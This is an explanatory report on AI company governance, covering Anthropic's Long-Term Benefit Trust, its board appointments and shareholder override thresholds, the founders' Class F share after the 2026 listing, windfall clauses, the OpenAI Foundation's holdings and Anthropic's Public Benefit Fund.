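Apart from electing and removing their directors, the trustees have a right to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. They also advise the board and executives, especially on AI's risks and its effects on society. The Class T share carries no economic rights and generally has no vote on other shareholder matters, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

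A right to notice is weaker than the right of approval that OpenAI's foundation has over a sale of the company or a change to its mission. To stop a planned sale, Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. An Anthropic spokesperson stressed this in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*, soon after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. But Anthropic's board can dismiss the chief executive, so the trustees have an indirect way to do it.

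Suppose the trustees want to replace Dario Amodei, who has led Anthropic since its founding. Four of the seven directors hold Class T seats, but suppose two of those four support Amodei, as do the other three directors. A motion to dismiss him would fail by five votes to two. The trustees could remove the two Class T directors who support him and elect replacements, and the motion might then pass by four votes to three. They could not be sure of this, because the new directors would have to judge for themselves what was best for the company.

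The extra step gives everyone time to reconsider, and trustees with other full-time jobs never have to run an AI company in a crisis. It also warns the chief executive and gives them time to rally the staff. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim. She could still imagine something like OpenAI's crisis happening there. Nothing in the trust would stop Anthropic's employees from threatening to leave, as OpenAI's did.

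Once elected, a Class T director has the same balancing duty as every other director of a public benefit corporation (PBC) and is not the trust's delegate. Anthropic's public descriptions of its structure include no equivalent of OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety questions.

The trustees' purpose includes the same balance, so a trustee who wanted to end all commercial work to reduce risk would have doubtful legal authority to do so. The trust's influence comes mainly from its power to remove directors. The risk of losing their seats for neglecting the mission gives directors a reason to take it seriously that directors of an ordinary PBC lack.

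### The directors it chose

The trust could already elect one director by December 2023, but it announced its first choice, Jay Kreps, in May 2024.

| Director | Joined | Background | Did the trust choose them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 | Co-founder and chief executive of the software company Confluent | Yes; he left in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | Co-founder of Netflix | Yes |
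| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | Former official in the Trump White House | Unclear |
| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | Chief executive of the drug maker Novartis | Yes |

When Narasimhan joined on April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan are three of the four trust appointees needed for that majority. Liddell could be the fourth, although the announcement of his appointment did not attribute it to the trust.

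Readers of a post by Stein-Perlman (2024), *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, thought Anthropic was more likely counting its president, Daniela Amodei, toward the majority announced in April. Common shareholders originally controlled her seat. On this account, the trust gained control of it in November 2024 and never replaced her. If so, the trust had chosen only three of the directors in that majority and had inherited Amodei, a co-founder and senior executive.

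Kreps resigned less than six weeks after that announcement. That left six directors. By Anthropic's count, the trust had appointed three of them, so its appointees lost their majority until someone filled his seat.

The complaint that the trust was slow is fair. It made its second appointment ten months after gaining the right to do so, and elected a majority 17 months after the charter allowed it. Anthropic can reply that in 2023 it promised only that the trust would elect a majority within four years, and that the trust did so with more than a year to spare. But the gradual phase-in doesn't explain the delay, because the charter's schedule already included it. While the trust left its powers unused, it had less say over a company that was growing extremely fast.

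Critics also object that the trust has favored business leaders. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, left the board as Kreps arrived, and Stein-Perlman wished that someone focused on AI safety had replaced him. The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, defended the choice of Hastings by citing his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) notes that Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity.

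Business experience can help a director supervise executives. A drug company head like Narasimhan is used to waiting for test results before selling a product. He now serves with Liddell on the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* But people who have run fast-growing companies may share the executives' instincts about growth, and few could check a technical claim that a model is safe. The rest would have to rely on someone else's judgment, which makes the trustees' own expertise more important.

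### How the trustees changed

All but one of the original trustees have left.

| Date | Change | Trustees afterward |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic introduces Shah, Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
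| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, stepped down to avoid possible conflicts with its policy work. Christiano went to the US government's AI Safety Institute, and in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. They had more expertise in AI safety than the other trustees. Replacing them took a long time, and the trust has not had five members since Matheny left.

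Cuéllar's departure raises a harder question about independence, because he left the trust after about seven months to work for Anthropic. The company announced on August 4, 2026, that Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, would become its first chief global affairs officer. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* reports that he answers to Daniela Amodei and manages relations with the US and other governments. Anthropic said it had wanted a consensus builder with government experience and knowledge of AI.

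The ban on holding equity does not remove the incentive of a future job at Anthropic. A trustee who hopes to work there may hesitate to remove a director whom its executives like. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar's work as a trustee, but a waiting period of a year or two before former trustees could join the company would remove most of the temptation.

Cuéllar's departure left the trust with two vacancies, and Stubbs filled only one of them, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*. Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating and advises the US government on defense and technology. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve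 during the 2008 financial crisis.

None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety research, although Financial Express lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees should have expertise. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic (2026) explained the mix of backgrounds by saying that AI would have significant effects on health, international security and society. That is a good reason to include an economist and a national security expert, but with one of the five seats empty, it is a weaker reason to have nobody who has spent years studying how an AI system might escape human control.

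### What the trustees get to see

The trustees depend on Anthropic for most of what they know about it. Under an agreement with the company, they can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or when a request is clearly unreasonable and the burden of meeting it would far outweigh the benefit to the trust. Morley and colleagues describe the trustees' power as broad, but do not say who settles disagreements over requests. At OpenAI, the foundation's board decides whether its own requests for support are reasonable.

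Anthropic is supposed to send the trustees some information without being asked. In 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that set out how it would test and secure more dangerous models. The board had to consult the trust before changing the policy, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic also committed to promptly sharing the results of its safety evaluations with the board and the trust, and to sending them a quarterly report that identified any failures to carry out the policy. Weinberg and Pau report that the trustees often attend board meetings too.

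These arrangements partly address the objection. A trustee who reads quarterly reports and listens to the board's discussions is better informed than most outsiders, and can notice if the company's account changes. But employees write the reports and run most of the tests, so the trust may never learn of a problem that they miss or play down. OpenAI's former directors had the same difficulty with safety reviews, even though they sat on the board. The trustees' right to request resources could help if they used it to hire their own technical experts.

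### How shareholders could override the trust

The 2023 terms allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. Until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, they could also agree on a change with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could make changes without the trustees.

Anthropic did not say at the time how large that supermajority had to be. Stein-Perlman argued that the trust might therefore be powerless in practice. He pointed out that the threat of an override could be enough to stop trustees from doing anything shareholders disliked. He also took the secrecy as a bad sign, because he could not see how publishing the percentage would hurt the company unless the terms were weak.

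Under Anthropic's charter, obtained from the state of Delaware, nobody can change the Class T provisions without a vote that reaches the "Transfer Approval Threshold". Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, describes two alternative ways to reach it, with stricter requirements starting one year after the final step of the phase-in. The 85% figure often reported for an override probably applies to the second way, after the stricter requirements take effect.

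| Period | Approval by separate groups | Approval by one large vote |
|---|---|---|
| Until a year after the phase-in | Majorities among the founders, the first major investors and other preferred shareholders | 75% |
| After that | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, plus approval by other groups | Reportedly 85% |

These thresholds made the trust considerably safer than Stein-Perlman had feared. Investors could not use the first route without the founders. Under an 85% rule, anyone with slightly more than 15% of the votes could block the second route. The seven founders each owned roughly 2% of Anthropic in August 2026, or about 14% together. Their share of the votes may have been larger because some big investors had no votes. In 2024, Anthropic said Amazon and Google held no voting shares and would not count toward a supermajority.

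The trust had less protection if the founders and investors agreed to weaken it. Stein-Perlman called it "a small positive update" that the charter contained nothing worse, but he kept his main concerns. His caution was reasonable, because the trust exists partly for cases where the founders themselves want something that would harm the public.

An override without the trustees' consent seems to conflict with the class vote that Delaware law gives the holder of a special share. The threshold's name suggests that shareholders may avoid this conflict by approving a transfer of the Class T share, which would give the class vote to a new holder without changing the share's rights. This is an inference, but Anthropic has considered the possibility of such a transfer. KSL reports that under the structure in its prospectus, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if someone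 not bound by the mission acquired the Class T stock.

The old override thresholds probably changed when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, because they counted votes by series of preferred stock, whereas the prospectus describes five classes of common stock. KSL, NDTV Profit and Financial Express reported on the prospectus but gave no new percentage for an override.

The new division of votes still limits who could override the trust. The founders' Class F share has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so outside investors could not override the trust without the founders if that vote decides the matter. The founders could not do it alone either if the rule still requires a supermajority. Any change to the charter would also need a resolution from the board, and the trust controls most of the board's seats. The listing therefore seems to have made the trust safer from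 investors but more dependent on the founders' continued support.

Outsiders can check the charter more easily than the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman posted the versions of the charter he obtained, and Willison (2026) used them to trace changes in the company's stated purpose. In 2021 the purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", which the company changed in later versions to humanity's long-term benefit.

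Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when Stein-Perlman criticized it in 2024. Its lawyers had disclosed the agreement's purpose, how trustees are chosen and how long they serve, and the three ways to amend the agreement. They had also disclosed that the company and some long-term shareholders can enforce it, but not how much stock those shareholders must own or for how long. A listed company normally has to file the main documents that define its shareholders' rights, so the public should now be able to see more of the terms than in 2024.

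## What happens to mission control when the company's shares are sold to the public?

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the buyers got a claim on its profits but almost no say in how it pursues its mission. The Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders gained power because they control a new share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

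Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. The draft contained no founder share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), in which a deal lawyer compares seven versions of the document. In September the company asked its existing shareholders to approve a founder share, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) likens to the founders' control of the software company Palantir. Founders who wait until after a listing to seek such control risk a lawsuit. The founders of the internet company Cloudflare tried to add it seven years after its listing and were sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery.

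### Who holds which shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only two of them carry a right to profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | Public investors, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| Class F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
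| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain special matters only | No |
| Anthropic's non-voting partner shares | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

According to NDTV Profit, the partner shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. A planned public benefit fund would also hold shares of this kind, so it would have no vote.

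The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann is not a member, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is "often referred to as a co-founder".

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees get the votes attached to their shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. He also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

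### Three seats that outsiders cannot win

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a director whom Anthropic had not yet named in September hold the three board seats that shareholders elect, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. When Anthropic announced in April that the trust had appointed a majority of the board, it was unclear whether Daniela Amodei held one of these seats.

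Suppose every outside investor wants to replace all three directors, and the general shareholder vote consists of 1,000 votes, 501 from the Class F share and 499 from the Class A shares. The founders also own Class A shares. After the listing, each had about 3.2% of that class, or 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express, so together they have about 112 of the 499 votes. The outside investors have the other 387 and lose each seat by 613 to 387.

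The founders don't need those 112 votes to win. Even if all 499 Class A votes went to the outsiders' candidates, the Class F share would still defeat them by 501 to 499. Issuing more Class A shares wouldn't help the outsiders either. As Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains, the Class F share has no fixed number of votes, and its weight adjusts to 50.1% each time shareholders vote.

Any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share, so the Amodeis, who are brother and sister, need to persuade only two of the other five. If the remaining three founders sided with the outside investors, the share would still cast all 501 of its votes for the majority's candidates, and the investors would lose by 565 to 435. Even if the investors won all three seats, the trust's four directors could outvote theirs.

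### When the founders disagree

Seven people can't tie if they all vote yes or no, but they could deadlock if one of them abstained or left, or on a decision for which Founder LLC requires more than a simple majority. In a deadlock, the Class F share's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided enough Class A holders take part.

Suppose six founders remain and split three to three over a merger. If 60% of the Class A votes favor the merger, 60% of the Class F votes are counted for it too, and it passes. The outside investors, who normally decide nothing, would probably determine the result. The Legal 500 column admits that its writer wouldn't have thought to give the tie-break to the public. The rule gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences in private.

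### What the founders and the trust can each block

The board must propose any sale of the company, and shareholders must then approve it. The trust's directors could block a sale by refusing to propose it, and the founders could block one by voting it down. Neither side needs the outside investors' votes unless the founders are deadlocked.

The four directors whom the trust elects could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive even if all seven founders objected. He could keep his board seat, since the founders control that election. He might also keep his vote in Founder LLC. According to The Straits Times, a founder loses membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", and a dismissal over strategy might not count as cause.

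The founders could then ask employees to help them overrule the trust. In 2023, without a formal vote, OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Sam Altman back by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a vote they could use in a similar dispute, and those who have promised more of their stock to charity have more influence.

### How founder control ends

The Class F share has no expiry date. If Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible members for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. If five of the seven founders left on January 1, 2040, the share could last until late June 2041. The remaining two could apparently direct it until then, if they agreed.

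Successors count toward the minimum of three, so founder control could outlast the founders. It could also end early if a supermajority of the founders has Anthropic redeem the share or if Founder LLC is dissolved.

Once the Class F share no longer exists, Class A holders elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, and the employees' special votes end. The board also divides into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. KSL describes this as an old defense against hostile takeovers that most large American companies have abandoned in this century. With seven directors, only two or three seats would come up each year, so a hostile buyer might need several annual meetings to win the three seats that shareholders elect, and the trust's four directors would still be a majority.

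Investors would need 85% of all Class A shares to take the trust's seats as well, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), a column by a former investment banker. The trust therefore becomes harder to override when the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on, although he thinks its members are better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety.

### Controlled-company status

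Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, exempts controlled companies from some of its governance rules. A company normally counts as controlled when one holder has most of the votes for directors. The Legal 500 links Anthropic's status to the founders' Class F share, which the company issued just before the offering so that it would qualify as soon as trading began. But KSL and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* trace the status to the trust, which elects most of the board. If they are right, the exemptions could continue long after the Class F share ceases to exist.

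Anthropic uses one of these exemptions to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee, which would otherwise have to consist of independent directors. She is the company's president, chairs its board and is the chief executive's sister. Such a committee usually proposes candidates for the board, which supervises both siblings. However, she has no vote on whom the trust appoints, and Financial Express reports that most directors are independent, as are all members of the audit and compensation committees.

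SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, planned to use the same status much more aggressively by going without an independent board or compensation committee, according to Whitehead in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*.

### Why investors bought anyway

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of their stock. It said they could not change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". It also warned that the structure could obstruct an unwelcome merger or an attempt to remove directors, and that the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders might have different interests from other shareholders.

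Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, called the design "deviously self-serving" and wanted a much larger discount on the shares. Investors still ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, according to a Bloomberg report cited in a Business Times column. The column attributes part of this demand to scarcity, since only about 6% of the company was on offer. Investors may also have disliked the structure but ordered shares anyway because the company was growing so fast.

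Some investors could not easily avoid owning Anthropic's shares. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, oversees pension funds for more than 750,000 people. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reports that on October 15 he urged the company to delay its listing until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. The funds had only about $7 million invested in Anthropic, through private equity. But they also track the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, so they would automatically become long-term investors once Anthropic joined it, a spokesperson said in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. Anthropic listed five weeks after Levine's letter.

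Nasdaq's new rules let a very large company join its main index after 15 trading days instead of three months. Index funds must then buy the stock, and Whitehead warned in May that this automatic buying weakens investors who want better governance. A founder has less reason to offer shareholders more rights if many of them have to buy anyway.

### Multiple votes at Meta and SpaceX

Founders of technology companies usually keep control through shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares in Meta carry ten votes each, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Considers Super-Voting Shares for Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. He owns about 14% of the company and casts about 61% of the votes. Anthropic's founders also have about 61% of the general vote, counting their Class A shares, but it takes four of them to direct the Class F share, and they can't elect most of the board.

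Musk has even more control at SpaceX. According to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk is building a form of capitalism*, he has about 85% of the votes, can pass his special shares to his heirs through trusts, and can be removed only by a vote of the share class he controls.

Ten-vote shares would have given Anthropic's founders more power at first. They own about 22% of the Class A stock, so with ten votes per share to everyone else's one, they would have had about three-quarters of the vote. But they have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. If those shares dropped to one vote each when donated, the founders would be left with about a third of the vote. The Class F share lets them give away much of their stock and keep control, as long as they retain a minimum holding.

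The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association that represents pension funds and other large shareholders, opposes all such arrangements. In 2025 it extended its policy of one vote per share to cover any device with an effect similar to unequal votes (CII's *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock*). The CII Research and Education Fund's *Misalignment Under the Radar* (2024) describes nine of these devices, including golden shares. It cites the Fund's earlier finding that companies with both unequal votes and a staggered board returned less to shareholders than benchmark indices. It also cites evidence that institutions invest less in companies with unequal votes, and buy more once those companies give every share the same vote.

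These findings come from an organization whose members lose influence under unequal voting. They also measure shareholders' returns, which Anthropic says it may sacrifice, so they are poor evidence about whether founder control protects a mission.

Time limits on founders' extra votes are a common compromise. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that a founder's special insight tends to fade while the harm from being unable to replace the founder grows. They proposed that extra votes expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders extend them. Anthropic set no such limit, and Dario Amodei was 43 when the company listed, so founder control could last for decades.

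A time limit might help less at an AI company than elsewhere. Mowshowitz expects the founders' share to end well after Anthropic expects the singularity, a runaway acceleration in AI progress. If that timing is right, a limit of about ten years could leave the founders in charge of the most dangerous decisions and remove them only afterward.

### Does founder control protect the mission?

Anthropic justifies the Class F share by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It says in the prospectus that it gave up revenue by choosing not to build image and video generators, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual cybersecurity skills. The Business Times says that control lets Dario Amodei say no to the Pentagon. All of these decisions are evidence that the founders will sometimes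 give up revenue for the mission, but they were made before the Class F share existed, when the founders did not need 50.1% of the vote to make them.

The trust already protected Anthropic from most of what hostile investors could do, since it elects most of the board, which must propose any merger or charter amendment. Without the Class F share, investors who won every general vote would have gained three of the seven seats and the power to reject deals. The Class F share prevents this, but its larger effect is on the balance between the founders and the trust, because the founders are now sure of three seats and need only the employees' help to overrule the trustees.

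That could be useful if the trustees act foolishly. Fortune (2026), describing the paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counts only three for-profit companies that have ever had mission guardians with power to override investors. One arrangement failed spectacularly, one "already melted down once", and the third was Anthropic's. The count must use a narrow definition, since the Novo Nordisk Foundation overrode other investors in 2025 without a similar collapse. But that foundation owns a quarter of the company, so it loses money if the business suffers. Anthropic's founders would also lose money if their company suffered, but its trustees would not.

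The founders' financial stake also makes them less reliable guardians of the mission. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion column, puts each founder's fortune at about $20 billion, or about $4 billion after the charitable pledge. The columnist worries mainly about groupthink. Former employees told the columnist that the house view on existential risk was hard to contradict at Anthropic. Seven founders can correct one another's individual mistakes, but they are a poor check on a belief they all share, and their control over the company is greatest when they agree.

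Shareholders sometimes press for more caution rather than more profit, as Levine did with Anthropic. At Meta, activist shareholders spent years trying to raise children's safety at annual meetings while the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. All ten shareholder proposals at its 2026 meeting failed. Anthropic's founders could defeat a proposal for stricter safety testing as easily as one for higher dividends.

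The listing left Anthropic with two controlling groups that outside shareholders can't remove. Meta has only Zuckerberg, because no trust there can replace the directors he prefers. If Anthropic's founders turned against the mission, the trustees could still elect directors who would resist them, but only until the founders won over enough employees to overrule the trust.

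## Can shares or profits be set aside for humanity?

One body can control a company while another has a claim on its money. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has only control, Patagonia's Holdfast Collective has only the dividends, and OpenAI's foundation has both kinds of rights. AI developers have earmarked stock worth hundreds of billions of dollars for the public, but few of these arrangements require anyone to pay the money out.

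### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of any extremely large profits it earns. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2019) to help people who lose their jobs to automation and to spread AI's gains beyond shareholders. They meant profits that no company could earn without a breakthrough that transformed the economy, and they wanted companies to sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning that much.

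The clause works like an income tax, except that its brackets depend on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The last column gives a hypothetical example for 2060, in which a company earns $5 trillion and gross world product is $268 trillion.

| Slice of the company's annual profit | Rate | Payment in the example |
|---|---|---|
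| Up to 0.1% of world product | 0% | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Not reached |

The company owes $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. Since no rate exceeds 50%, it always gains by earning more. Under OpenAI's profit cap, by contrast, an investor who had reached her cap got nothing from further growth.

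O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would find ways around the clause, and the brackets would create one. If the company in the example split in half, each half would earn $2.5 trillion and stay out of the 20% bracket. Together they would owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. To prevent this, the contract would have to count the profits of related companies together.

The argument that an ordinary company may lawfully sign rests on the business judgment rule and on how little the promise costs when the company makes it. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060 and would owe the same amount every year forever after that. They put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (A discount rate of exactly 10% gives more than $1 billion, so they seem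 to have used a slightly higher one.) They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable then and eventually brought him more than $5 billion.

This argument weakens as the windfall becomes more likely. If the chance were 20% instead of 1%, the expected cost would be about $13 billion. Directors of an ordinary company would have trouble defending that as a routine gift, though directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) would find it easier.

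No AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause. Signing would cost little today, because payments would begin only at annual profits of over $100 billion, a threshold tied to world product, which is more than $100 trillion a year. Mowshowitz cites figures that put Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its adjusted operating margin at 11%. At that rate, its profit would be about $7 billion a year.

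Some critics would rather have governments tax such profits and let elected politicians spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. But they point out that a clause needs only a company's consent, not a political majority, and could send money abroad, whereas a national government would mostly spend its tax revenue at home.

### What the OpenAI Foundation owns and gives away

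OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares. By the end of that year the Foundation's equity was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, about $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the total makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States.

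The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little compared with what it holds. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when the new for-profit subsidiary took over most of the work, and that it granted $7.6 million in 2024. In 2025 it gave away about $41 million, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. Nearly all of that went to 208 community organizations and other nonprofits under one $50 million program, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

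The Foundation's grantmaking sped up in 2026. In March it pledged to grant at least $1 billion within a year for health research, protection against AI's risks, and people whose work or mental health AI affects. By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It seems to be keeping that pledge. Its October 2025 promise to spend $25 billion on health and AI resilience has no deadline.

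American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion. That rule doesn't apply to public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit has been one. Most of the Foundation's wealth is shares in an unlisted company, which it can't spend directly. It could sell some of those shares and still appoint the company's directors through its Class N stock.

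Several of the people who direct the grants came from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, leads the work on AI resilience, and Anna Makanju, a former vice president, runs the program for civil society. They know the technology well, but they may be less inclined than outsiders to fund research that embarrasses the company.

### Was the nonprofit paid enough?

In OpenAI's restructuring, the nonprofit exchanged its claim on all profits above investors' caps for a share of every dollar of profit. The old claim was like a stock option, worth a great deal if the company became enormously profitable and almost nothing otherwise.

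The table uses figures from Elon Musk's lawyers, in which the nonprofit would get 2% until outside investors had taken $261 billion. For simplicity, it assumes that the nonprofit would have received everything after that, and that its new stake stays at 26%. The last column shows the result if all the caps grew by 20% a year for ten years, as Microsoft's could from 2025, which would raise the $261 billion to about $1.6 trillion.

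| Total profit that OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's new 26% stake | Old claim, fixed caps | Old claim, caps after ten years' growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $52 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| $1 trillion | $260 billion | $739 billion | $20 billion |
| $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $3.4 trillion |

With fixed caps, the nonprofit's old claim is worth more than its new stake once payouts pass about $350 billion. With growing caps, that point moves above $2 trillion. The new stake is therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, but worse if it succeeds on the scale its founders predicted. The nonprofit's original purpose was largely to prepare for success on that scale. The warrant, which pays only if the share price soars, makes up some of the difference.

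No court has decided whether the price was fair, because Musk lost his lawsuit by filing it too late. The calculation also leaves out the value of the authority the nonprofit gave up, such as its power to decide what happened to artificial general intelligence. A fair price for the shares would address only whether OpenAI's wealth pays for charity. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that whether OpenAI's products serve humanity is just as important.

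### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, 2026, a month before its listing, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups, such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. The company had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, and said the pace of progress might call for something bolder.

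The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving. This flexibility is an advantage because American charities face legal limits on whom they can pay and why. But Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, points out in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that the LLC doesn't have to give anything away and that Anthropic could take all the money back.

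Suppose investors hold 95 shares in Alder Medicines, the fictional antibiotics maker, and Alder puts five new shares into an LLC that it wholly owns. If Alder pays a dividend of $1 a share, the LLC receives $5, which stays with Alder. The investors still own the entire business. The public gains, and the investors give something up, only when the LLC gives its shares to someone else or sells them and donates the proceeds. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's 5% is closer to a plan to give than to a gift until the fund starts spending.

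Anthropic also promised that nobody would use the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving in any country, whereas Patagonia's Holdfast Collective can spend freely on politics. The promise does not cover political spending from Anthropic's other money. Anthropic set this rule for itself, while federal tax law prohibits ordinary charities from supporting candidates.

The fund's shares carry no votes, so it can't add to management's voting power at shareholder meetings. In October Anthropic had not yet said who would run the fund. It promised details in the coming months, along with a report on its progress toward its mission, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

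### How large the fund could become

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in its value above a set baseline. It could measure each rise against the original baseline or against the previous milestone. If the company's value quadruples from the baseline, the first method adds 12%, because a 300% rise contains six steps of 50%. The second adds only 6%, because the milestones come at 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and about 5.06 times the baseline, and the company has reached only the first three.

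| Company's value | Fund's largest stake, steps measured from the baseline | Fund's largest stake, steps measured from the last milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the baseline | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 9% | 7% |
| 4 times | 17% | 11% |
| 10 times | 41% | 15% |

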